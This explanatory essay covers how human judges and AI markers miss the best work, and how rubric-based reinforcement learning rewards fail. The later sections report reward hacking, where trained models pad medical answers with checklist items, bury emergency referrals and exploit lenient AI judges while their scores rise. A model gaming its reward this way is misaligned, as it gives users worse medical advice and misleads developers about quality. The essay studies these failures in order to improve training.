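*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is best known for showing that weak performers overrate themselves, but one of its experiments tested how well people judge others. Eighty-four Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter estimated how many answers were correct on each of five other students' papers. The estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.37 on average for the weaker students and 0.66 for the stronger ones. The weaker students were wrong by about 3.5 questions per paper and the stronger by 1.8.

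These correlations are rough because there were only five papers per person, and the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. The experiment also covered papers of every standard, so it doesn't show whether the best ones were especially hard to recognise.

Critics argue that the better-known finding about self-assessment is a statistical artefact. Researchers typically use the same test score to sort people into groups and to check their estimates of themselves, so random error alone can make low scorers look overconfident. In response, *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites studies that sorted people by a separate measure and still found the effect. The dispute hardly affects the grading experiment, because its researchers checked the estimates against other people's scores.

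The difficulty of recognizing the best performers is called the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. Dunning described his later experiments on it in an undated *Q&A* with SmartPlanet. People took a test of logical reasoning and then estimated the scores on other students' papers, which ranged from terrible to perfect. They easily spotted a paper with about 4 correct answers out of 20, but on average they thought a perfect paper had only 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates didn't improve accuracy, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

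Judges could produce these results simply by marking papers against their own answers, without any special inability to recognize top performers. Suppose a judge would answer 13 of 20 questions correctly on a test with five options per question. A perfect paper matches the judge's answers on those 13 questions, so it gets 13. If mistakes are spread at random, a paper with 4 correct answers matches the judge on an average of 2.6 correct answers and 1.4 wrong ones, so it gets 4 on average. The judge therefore scores the weak paper accurately on average but gives the perfect paper seven marks too few. This fits Dunning's figures well, since 45 students in one of the 1999 experiments averaged 12.9 out of 20 on a similar logic test.

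Under these assumptions the judge's scores are too close together, but the papers mostly stay in the right order, which could be enough for a board that only wanted a ranking. The order becomes unreliable when judges and candidates share the same mistakes. In an example from Dunning (2022), £100 invested for 20 years at 5% compound interest grows to £265, but people who think that money grows in a straight line confidently answer £200. Judges who share this belief would mark £265 wrong and £200 right. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* describes something similar in groups, where the best member's decisions can look like mistakes to everyone else.

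Most of these experiments tested undergraduates on questions with a single right answer. Professional examiners know far more about their subject, and they can give credit for a good argument even if they disagree with its conclusion. Still, a better answer should be easy to recognise in a logic test, because anyone can in principle work it out. If people miss better answers there, examiners have little reason to assume they will notice every improvement in a consultation or an essay.

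### Whether judges should teach at the level they judge

Whitehouse and Pollitt looked at how much judges' backgrounds matter when they compare real exam work. In their study for AQA, 23 judges ranked 564 AS-level geography essays about managing river floods. Sixteen had recently examined for AQA, and the other seven had no relevant examining experience. Together they made 3,519 decisions without a mark scheme. The scale separation reliability was 0.97, though adaptive pairing probably inflated it.

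Two of the judges taught only GCSE, one level below the essays. Their misfit, or disagreement with the fitted ranking, averaged 1.19, compared with 0.82 for judges who taught both GCSE and AS or A level, and 0.67 for those who taught only AS and A level. Whitehouse and Pollitt take this as evidence that judges are more consistent if they teach at the level they judge.

That is plausible, but two people are very weak evidence for it. Their misfit figures had a standard deviation of 0.28, so one must have been about 1.39 and the other about 0.99. Most of the difference comes from the person with the higher figure. The lower figure is almost exactly the value the statistical model predicts, and it looks high only because the rest of the judges agreed unusually well.

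Neither examining experience nor training made a significant difference to misfit, although some judges had a full day of training and others a 40-minute telephone call. Whitehouse and Pollitt also cite a 2007 study by Meadows and Billington, in which trainee teachers with a day's training marked parts of a GCSE English paper almost as reliably as experienced examiners. A board short of judges could reasonably try people with less experience, as long as they know the subject.

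Slower judges tended to have higher misfit, with a correlation of 0.60. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest that slow judges may have been looking for qualities that didn't match what they found in the essays. But the slowest judge, an experienced examiner who took about eight minutes per pair, agreed well with the others, so speed is a poor reason to remove a judge.

The judges' ranking correlated at 0.63 with the marks from the real exam, which Whitehouse and Pollitt consider very low. They suggest judges and markers may have used different criteria. The judges' comments support this to some extent, since several praised the strength or depth of an argument, and the word "argument" doesn't appear in the mark scheme. The judges may have given credit for a real quality that the scheme left out, or they may have been swayed by confident prose.

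The correlation is weaker evidence that the judges and markers used different criteria. In an earlier study of a similar question, the marks of two markers correlated at only 0.59. If that is typical, even a perfect measure of essay quality should correlate with one marker's marks at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. Much of the disagreement between the judges and the marks could therefore be random error in the marks.

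A short test of candidate judges would be a safer basis for a board's choice than their standing in the field. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts' opinions of one another were consistent but poorly predicted who did well. Reputation may reflect someone's career more than how well they would judge a particular paper.

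### AI systems as markers

AI systems can mark thousands of essays without tiring, and some have more subject knowledge than many examiners. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), from a research project at Cambridge, tested whether they can also identify the best work. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark psychology exam essays from three British universities. The table compares the models' combined marks with the examiners' original marks.

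| University | Same degree class as the examiner | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation with the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

All three models marked the strongest essays lower than examiners did and the weakest higher. The average gap was several points for essays that examiners had given 75, a clear first, and for those given 50. The pattern persisted even with the best of the prompts the researchers tried, and when they combined the three models. A 2026 study of bioscience marking also found that AI marks were pulled toward the middle.

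Some of this would happen with a second human examiner too. Examiners overrate some essays by chance, and overrated essays are more common among those with the highest marks. Suppose marks average 60 and two examiners' marks correlate at 0.59, as in the geography study. An essay that gets 75 from the first examiner will then get about 69 on average from the second, even if both are equally generous. Comparing the models with a second examiner would show how much of the gap is due to the models.

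OPRAISE also reports the spread of the AI marks as a fraction of the spread of the human marks. This ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Random error widens the spread of human marks, so a marker who made no random errors would have a fraction of only about 0.77, by the same calculation as before. Claude's narrower spread is therefore not necessarily a fault, but Gemini's probably is.

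If marks are too close together, a board can stretch the scale, but stretching can't correct the order of the essays. The rank correlations show that the models often ordered them differently from the examiners. One reason may be that the models gave slightly higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. These features mostly had a negligible effect on the examiners' marks.

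Other results are more favourable. In a 2026 study of GCSE marking, the best models agreed with examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. No More Marking reports that its AI and human judges agree on 81% to 83% of pairs. Even in OPRAISE's results, agreement at Cambridge was close to what one would expect between two human examiners. Newer models have also replaced the three OPRAISE tested. The large differences between universities suggest the type of exam matters, so a university should test a model on its own essays before relying on the model's marks.

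A test of an AI judge should also look at the top essays separately, because an overall agreement rate can hide serious mistakes about them. A hundred essays make 4,950 possible pairs. Suppose an AI judge ranks the best five below the next 45 but otherwise agrees perfectly with an ideal judge. It gets 225 pairs wrong, so its agreement rate is still 95.5%, and it would be excellent for almost any purpose other than awarding prizes.

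### When judges agree and are wrong

Of the two history essays about the revolt, the better one is Essay A, which traces both standard explanations to a misdated letter. If nine judges in ten learned those explanations and prefer Essay B, two judges chosen at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), about the same rate as No More Marking reports for its pairs.

More judges help only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. When a single judge picks the wrong essay 90% of the time, the majority of three judges is wrong 97% of the time, and the majority of 11 is almost always wrong. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, warns organisations that the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead when too few people recognise the best idea.

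The AI models in OPRAISE's study may share a bias. Their marks hardly changed when they marked the same essays repeatedly over five days. They also agreed well with one another, with every pair scoring above 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their combined marks agreed less with the examiners' marks, scoring 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. Averaging several markers removes errors that differ between them but leaves the preferences they share, such as the one for longer essays.

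This doesn't prove that the examiners were right. OPRAISE uses their marks as the standard because universities accept academic judgement, while acknowledging that it is imperfect. The examiners could share a bias, perhaps towards the arguments they teach. Script concordance tests have the same weakness, since their best-scoring answer is the one that most of the panel chose.

### Checks that don't rely on the judges' own level

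Sometimes a board can wait and see who was right. A doctor's diagnosis can be compared with what surgeons later find, and an economist's forecast with what happens. But waiting delays the assessment, and luck can affect the outcome, as when a patient recovers despite bad treatment. Selection also limits the evidence, because a university that rejects a brilliant applicant may never learn how that person would have done there.

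Later acclaim is a weaker check than a later diagnosis because it also comes from judges. In the SmartPlanet interview, Dunning mentions the film *Vertigo*, which flopped when it came out and topped a British Film Institute poll about 50 years later. Critics may have needed time to understand it, or the later critics may have shared a fashion, as the earlier ones did.

For most exams, outcomes come too late, but examiners can test parts of the work right away. They can repeat a calculation, run a program or look up a source. In the example of the revolt, an archivist could check the date of the letter without judging which essay is better. These tests should inform the judgement rather than replace it, because a board that only counted verified facts would be using another checklist.

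A board can test the judges in a similar way. A specialist takes a strong piece of work and makes a second copy with one subtle error, and the judges have to say which copy is better. A judge who guesses has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more out of 20 pairs right. The most useful errors are popular misconceptions, such as £200 in place of £265, because they expose a preference for the familiar as well as a gap in knowledge. The test only covers errors that the specialist can recognise, so it can't show whether a judge would appreciate an idea that is new to everyone.

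Asking judges to explain their choices can help with such ideas. In the example with Essays A and B, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten judges prefers A. The others would outvote that judge, but a written reason that mentions the misdated letter could make them reconsider. Whitehouse and Pollitt told their judges to keep comments to a sentence at most, to avoid slowing them down or interfering with their overall impression. That limit makes sense for 3,519 decisions, but a board could ask for fuller reasons when judges disagree about one of the best essays.

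Someone still has to decide whose reasons are better. *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment* discusses signs by which non-experts might recognise an expert. One, from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is the ability to rebut a rival's arguments. A board could therefore show each judge the other's reasons, invite replies, and have a third person check which objections remain unanswered. That is often easier than judging the essays from scratch. This approach worked for Andre Kueh's proof at the 2005 Olympiad. When the work is harder to check, a skilled debater might win even if the other person is the better judge.

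Disputed cases can also go to someone more expert. In the geography study, 20 of the 564 essays drew unusually inconsistent decisions. Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest sending such essays to senior judges, chosen for their consistency, who would compare them with essays whose place in the ranking is well established. But when the concern is that judges may overlook exceptional work, it would be better to choose people who have shown on an independent test that they know more. If nobody knows more than the candidate about the whole subject, specialists in neighbouring fields could each check the part they know best.

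An essay that all the judges underrate in the same way never becomes a disputed case. The board should therefore also send the reviewers a random sample of essays on which the judges agreed, without revealing the result. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the reviewers find nothing wrong in 30 essays, as many as one in ten of the undisputed essays could still be in the wrong place.

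## How rubric rewards fail when an AI system outperforms the rubric's authors

An examiner who overlooks a brilliant answer costs one candidate some marks. The same mistake has further consequences when developers train an AI system with a rubric reward, because the score changes how the system answers next time. Developers use these rewards mainly for questions whose answers a program can't check, such as requests for medical advice. One round of training usually goes like this:

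1. Someone writes a rubric for a particular prompt and gives each criterion a weight, positive for things the answer should contain and negative for faults. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. Language models wrote those in RubricHub, a collection that two of the studies below used for training.
2. The AI system in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the prompt, often eight.
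3. Another AI model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A formula combines these decisions into a reward.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical formula. It adds the absolute weights of the desired things an answer contains and the faults it avoids, then divides by the total absolute weight. Suppose a user writes that their father has had chest pain for an hour, and the rubric has a weight of 4 for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for listing other symptoms to watch for, 2 for suggesting that they get his medicines ready, and −2 for advising them to wait. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance gets (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6. An answer that lists the symptoms and suggests getting the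 medicines ready, but doesn't mention an ambulance or advise waiting, also gets 0.6, from (2 + 2 + 2) / 10.

The most common training algorithm in these studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt, by calculating an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one step. If every answer in a group gets the same high score, even an excellent one has an advantage of zero.

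### Groups in which every answer gets full marks

If each of the eight answers in a group independently has a 90% chance of full marks, all eight get them in 43% of groups (0.9^8). If the chance is 98%, this happens in 85% of groups. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so training on them doesn't teach the policy which answers are better, but the developer still pays to generate and judge all eight.

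Real prompts vary in difficulty, which makes matters worse. If the policy gets full marks every time on half the prompts and 80% of the time on the rest, its average rate is still 90%, but 58% of groups contain only full marks.

The policy may learn the wrong thing from the remaining groups, whose scores are unequal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a single trivial deduction can change the policy as much as a serious one. If seven answers score 1.0 and one scores 0.8, the seven have an advantage of about +0.38 and the eighth about −2.65. The advantages are practically the same if the eighth scores 0.98. Now suppose that every answer deserves full marks, but the judge wrongly deducts marks from 2% of answers. About 15% of groups of eight will then have unequal scores, and everything the policy learns from them will come from the judge's mistakes. Answers that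 take an unfamiliar but better approach are probably among the most likely to lose marks.

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often groups tie. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model that alternated on a fixed schedule between answering prompts and writing rubrics, and tested it on 100 prompts at five points. The share of groups with identical rewards was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 during the second half of training.

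When researchers used their own training method, all eight answers received the same reward in 24.5% of 32,653 groups. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. A tie doesn't show whether the answers differed, so some of these groups may have contained eight very similar answers. The judge was a small model that gave each answer one overall score, and a more discerning judge might have separated some of the tied answers.

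A developer could restore a training signal by adding imaginary answers with a reward of zero to each tied group, so that all the real answers score above the average. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tried this with a 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO averaged 38.7 over eight benchmarks, while the four versions with imaginary answers averaged between 32.4 and 36.6. The added zeros reinforce all the real answers in a tied group equally, so the policy does not learn which is best.

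### Points for saying more

A score reversal is worse than a tie because it moves the policy in the wrong direction, while a tie only wastes training. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI found an example in medicine when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's rubrics with a strong AI judge. Three leading models from different companies then compared the trained model's answers with those it had given before training. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose its earlier answer on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld.

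On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. They rated overall quality 1.02 points lower.

To look for the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that give credit for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors and other faults carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable because an expert can list what a good answer should mention but can hardly list every way an answer could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

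Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics and also put 76.1% of the weight on inclusion, so automatic writing alone doesn't explain the problem with RubricHub's rubrics. Clinical checklists had a very similar problem in 1999, when practising physicians scored lower on them than trainees did. Both the rubrics and the checklists give points for broad coverage.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar decline, measured with criteria written by physicians. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The coverage score used the criteria for each individual case. The appropriateness score used a separate set that physicians had agreed on for judging whether an answer makes the right decision for the particular user. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

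The trained model wrote about four times as much as before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in a lot of text. In another case, the model wrote 2,165 characters before advising the user to call the emergency services.

The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much the reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore drop the key decision, name one more item and still earn a higher reward. Identifying an emergency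 may earn no more than a reminder to drink plenty of water, which is much easier to produce.

The two studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues point to faults that the rubrics don't mention, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to adding up criteria one by one. That study kept every criterion word for word but grouped them, and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, like the conjunctive standards that some medical schools use. This raised appropriateness to 34.9, recovering about a third of the decline. Having the judge give a single score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

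Adding up criteria therefore probably causes some of the loss, but most of it remains, and criteria missing from the rubrics could explain much of what remains. Making a rubric stricter can also bring back the first problem. When the researchers merged each rubric into one all-or-nothing item, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards.

AI models did the judging in both studies, and they didn't always agree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In creative writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. The decline in medicine is well supported, but the results don't show that rubric rewards always make answers worse.

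Both policies were also small models, far less capable than a good physician. The studies show that score reversal can begin well before an AI system outperforms the rubric's authors. A system that outperforms them would face the same incentive to pad its answers. It could lose points, as experienced doctors do, for leaving out something irrelevant.

### Mistakes that the judge lets through

Even a sensible criterion fails if the judge wrongly gives credit for it. For each 25-step period of training, Mahmoud and colleagues had their three leading models check the criteria that the policy had just started to get credit for. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, all three models rejected 39% of this new credit in medicine at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and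 between 19% and 28% in science.

The weak judge's mistakes were mostly ordinary. It accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, assumed that an answer had stated something it only hinted at, or gave credit for being on the right topic. The stronger judge made much the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many. HealthBench scores confirm that the weak judge's errors harmed the policy trained with it. That policy's score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

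*MetaRubric* (2026) points out that GRPO makes such errors matter more. An answer that omits a required action but gets credit anyway can score as high as one that includes it, and so receive an equal or greater advantage. If this happens repeatedly, the policy learns to replace specific advice with general statements.

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous error. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows two answers with the same rubric score, although one recommends a hundred times the safe dose of a drug. To find out how often this happens, the researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to questions from three medical benchmarks. Another model then added a single error to each answer and left the rest unchanged. The researchers scored both versions of each answer on its benchmark's rubric.

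In all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with AUROC, which here is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher plus half the share of ties. A rubric that always detected the error would score 1, and random scoring would give 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, the highest of the three. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, scored close to 0.5.

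The errors were mostly serious. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous in this judgment for wrong doses and numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics caught least often.

Farrow and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the rubrics cover. A rubric's author can foresee that an answer might fail to send a seriously ill patient to hospital and write a criterion for it, but nobody can list every wrong number an answer might contain. The failure therefore comes partly from missing criteria, and not only from judges who can't tell good work from bad. A separate experiment suggests that the two interact, because results depended heavily on the judge's capability with a general rubric, but the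 differences between judges shrank with very specific criteria. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts, the AUROC for errors that were hard to spot fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

When a policy knows more than the rubric's authors, its answers will contain correct claims, and sometimes false ones, that the authors never thought to check. If the rubric doesn't check a drug's dose, for example, an answer with the correct dose and one with a false dose can get the same reward in training. If both score higher than the rest of their group, GRPO makes both more likely.

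Checking claims against outside sources helps only partly. An AI system looked up each claim in 380 pairs of answers, where each pair consisted of an original and a version with an added error that had received the same score. It flagged the added error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the originals. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the originals. Even so, a check that flags more than half of the original answers is of limited use as a training signal.

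### Scoring the experts on their own rubric

A developer can test a rubric's headroom, meaning how much improvement it can still register, by having experts answer the same prompts as the model and scoring both sets of answers the same way. If the experts score far above the model, the rubric can still register progress towards their level. The gap between the experts' score and the maximum shows how much room is left for answers better than theirs.

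*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for such a test. It has 718 simulated conversations in which a user talks about suicide or self-harm, each with a rubric and a reference answer from a clinician. The same AI judges scored the clinicians' and the models' answers. The clinicians' answers met 98.7% of the weighted criteria, while the best of 25 models met 88.4% and the median model met 71.4%.

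The rubrics can therefore show a model catching up with the clinicians' answers, but they could barely register any improvement beyond those answers, which score only 1.3 percentage points below the maximum. Ties at the maximum are not yet a problem, because even the best model met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations. If it had a 40.4% chance of full marks in every conversation, all eight answers in a group would get full marks in fewer than one in a thousand groups.

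Average scores can hide areas where models have little room left to improve. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria on not moralising and 94.5% of those on avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those on calming the situation.

Rein and colleagues treat the clinicians' score of 98.7% as evidence that the rubrics are achievable "rather than a human baseline" for how clinicians normally perform. The clinicians could see the rubric when they prepared their answers, and the models couldn't. A language model had also drafted 659 of the 718 answers, which the clinicians then revised. One of the three judges belonged to the same model family as the one that drafted the answers, so it might have favoured them, but the 59 answers that clinicians wrote from scratch scored slightly higher (99.5% against 98.6%).

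The gap between the best model and the clinicians may also overstate what the model has left to learn. The leading model wrote much longer replies than most, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. In another experiment, 22 of the models compared one of their own replies that failed a criterion with a reply that met it. They could usually identify the reply that met the criterion, but for 85% of the weight they had lost, they did not rate that reply as the better message. Rein and colleagues leave it to clinicians to decide whether the models are wrong or the clinicians who set the criteria asked for things that don't always help.

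The gap between human experts and models can be much larger in other fields. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of 413 business decisions, human experts solved more than 90% of the questions and the best models solved about half. The room left on the rubric depended on the judge. Human evaluators gave the model Fable 5 an average of 4.14 out of 5, and an AI judge gave it 4.54, nearly halfway from the human score to the maximum.

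### When the model has already passed the experts

A model that outscores experts can get full marks on nearly every answer. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 20 medical cases, each in four stages. Two physicians scored its 80 answers on a ten-point scale for how well doctors document their reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 answers. In an earlier study of the same cases, attending physicians got full marks on 28 of 80 answers and residents on 16 of 80.

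The scale worked well enough for physicians, who got full marks about a third of the time, but o1-preview got full marks 97.5% of the time. If a developer used the scale as a reward for o1-preview, all eight answers in a group would get full marks about 82% of the time.

That model dates from September 2024, and many better ones have followed. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applied an adapted version of the scale to 17 models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.58 out of 10. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.90 although it got only 56.4% of diagnoses right, below the median. A high score on such a scale therefore doesn't guarantee accurate diagnosis.

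An AI system can outscore experts without outperforming them. Brodeur and colleagues used five cases about managing patients, with rubrics that 25 physicians had helped develop. The model's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians without AI help. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that these rubrics mostly add points for each item an answer lists. One question offers 19 points over 22 items for investigating a patient's weight loss and deducts none for unnecessary tests, so a physician who orders only the tests that matter can't score highly.

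This is a serious objection to the size of the gap, and comparing the model with physicians from earlier studies adds to the uncertainty. But the critique goes too far in calling the model's advantage small or absent on tasks that require focused judgement. On six diagnostic cases, the model's estimated advantage over physicians was 20 percentage points, though with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. Its successor, o1, did better than two attending physicians at diagnosing real emergency patients when other physicians judged the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI models were probably the better diagnosticians in some of these tests, but the management rubrics can't show by how much.

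Once a model has surpassed the experts, a developer needs evidence from outside the rubric to tell whether higher scores reflect better answers or just skill at collecting points. A study by Salinas (2026) shows how to gather such evidence. Sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions about contract law, answered them, and judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI answers. According to the abstract on TaxProf Blog, the AI answers won 75% of the time. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers.

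A headroom test for such a model could combine these methods:

1. Experts answer the prompts without seeing the rubric.
2. Other specialists compare each expert's answer with the model's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which is which. They check facts where they can.
3. The usual judge scores both answers on the rubric.
4. The developer looks at the pairs in which the specialists clearly preferred the model's answer, and counts how often it scored higher, the same or lower.
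5. The developer adds one serious error to a copy of each of these answers, as Farrow and colleagues did, and checks whether the score falls.

Suppose specialists prefer the model's answer to the expert's in 100 pairs, and the model's answer scores higher on the rubric in 25 of them, the same in 60 and lower in 15. The 60 ties suggest that both answers reached the top of the scale or that the rubric leaves out whatever made the model's answers better. The 15 lower scores appear to reverse the specialists' ranking. A developer who looked only at average scores might see the model slightly ahead of the experts and think the rubric was working.

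The second step depends on specialists who can recognise the better answer. In the law study, the models did about as well as the best professor, so the other professors were judging work at a level some of their colleagues had reached. If a model were far ahead of every specialist, the specialists' preferences would be weaker evidence, and the developer would have to rely more on checkable facts and deliberately planted errors.

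## Which examining methods carry over to AI training

AI developers can use most of the examiners' remedies when a rubric no longer separates good answers from better ones. Researchers tried versions of several in 2026, nearly always on small models and with other AI models as judges. How well each remedy carries over depends on whether the rubric already gives the best answers full marks, omits something it should assess, or ranks answers in the wrong order.

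### Weighting criteria by difficulty

Examiners raise a test's ceiling with harder items. A developer can also get more information out of the items a rubric already has. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion as a test item. A network reads the prompt and the criterion and predicts the criterion's difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates strong answers from weak ones. The probability that an answer of quality z meets the criterion is

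P = F(a(z − b))

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of z that best explains which criteria the answer met and missed, assuming that quality follows a normal curve. This assumption keeps the estimate finite even for an answer that meets every criterion. The network keeps updating its predictions from the latest answers as the policy improves.

The method can separate answers that meet the same number of criteria, which the Rasch model can't. Even with equal discrimination for every criterion, it separated 83% of such pairs in medicine and 39% in science. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with it met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on ordinary weighted points, averaged over four datasets. On the hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, where a ceiling matters most, the gain was between 2.8 and 5.6 points. Each condition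 had only one training run, so some of the gain may be luck. The results also count only criteria met, so they don't measure whether the answers improved in ways that the rubrics omit.

This method may fail where clinical checklists do. It assumes that a better answer is more likely to meet each criterion, and meeting one more criterion always raises the reward. The trainee who did all twenty items on the chest pain checklist would therefore still score higher than the cardiologist who did twelve.

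The normal curve can even give a lower score to an answer that meets harder criteria. Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and equal discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that meets only the two easier criteria gets 0.34. One that meets only the two harder criteria gets 0.25, because under the model a strong answer is very unlikely to miss something easy. An expert who leaves out a routine step as irrelevant produces this pattern.

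### Splitting a criterion that every answer meets

When all eight answers in a group meet a criterion, changing its weight can't help tell them apart, because the criterion adds the same amount to every reward. *RuACT* (2026) reports that while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, all eight answers met the criterion in 36% of 122,768 observations, and none did in 25%. Answers that all met the criterion weren't necessarily equally good. In a separate test, an AI judge that graded more finely found differences in 71% of the cases where all eight had met it.

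RuACT therefore splits such a criterion into narrower ones. Another model proposes these "child" criteria, at first without seeing the answers, and the method keeps up to three that some but not all of the eight answers meet. The original criterion keeps half its weight, and the children share the other half. Suppose "recommends a follow-up appointment" is worth 4 points and every answer does so. Each answer then gets 2 points for the recommendation and can earn 1 more for saying when the appointment should be and 1 for naming symptoms that should prompt an earlier visit. This resembles the "done well" mark on some clinical checklists.

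The researchers tested the split criteria on 300 new groups of answers.

| Scoring | Pairs of answers with different rewards | Agreement with an independent AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching child criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled child criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled criteria separated the most pairs and agreed least with the judge, so a wider spread of rewards doesn't show that a rubric is better. Even the matching criteria were only modestly accurate. The agreement figures count a tied reward as half right, so if the other pairs kept their order, the newly separated pairs were in the right order only about 63% of the time.

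The effect on training was correspondingly small. Splitting alone raised the average over four benchmarks from 56.5 to 57.3. The full method reached 59.1 by also handling criteria that no answer met. It adds such a criterion to the prompt for a copy of the policy and trains the ordinary policy to imitate the copy's responses. In a test on 100 of these criteria, showing the model the criterion raised the success rate from 1% to 91%.

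Macinska and Benton found that marks within the top level of an essay mark scheme could be almost unrelated to candidates' other results, so subdividing criteria further will probably bring diminishing returns in AI training too. Criteria made by splitting an existing one also cover only what the original covered. For example, finer marks for referencing would not help a history essay whose merit is showing that a letter was misdated.

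### Revising the rubric during training

Exam boards revise a mark scheme between exams, but a developer can revise one during training. Chen and colleagues found that ties became more common when a model switched between answering and rubric-writing on a fixed schedule, and propose switching only when necessary. Their method ignores a tied group if its answers are similar in wording and meaning. If the answers differ, it treats the tie as a failure of the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as practice material for writing rubrics.

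The method measures saturation as the share of groups with a high average reward and little spread, smoothed over recent steps. When this share passes a threshold, the model stops training on prompts and practises writing rubrics. It returns to the prompts when its rubrics stop improving. The resulting policy averaged 73.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the best fixed-schedule method. Ties remained, but their share didn't keep growing.

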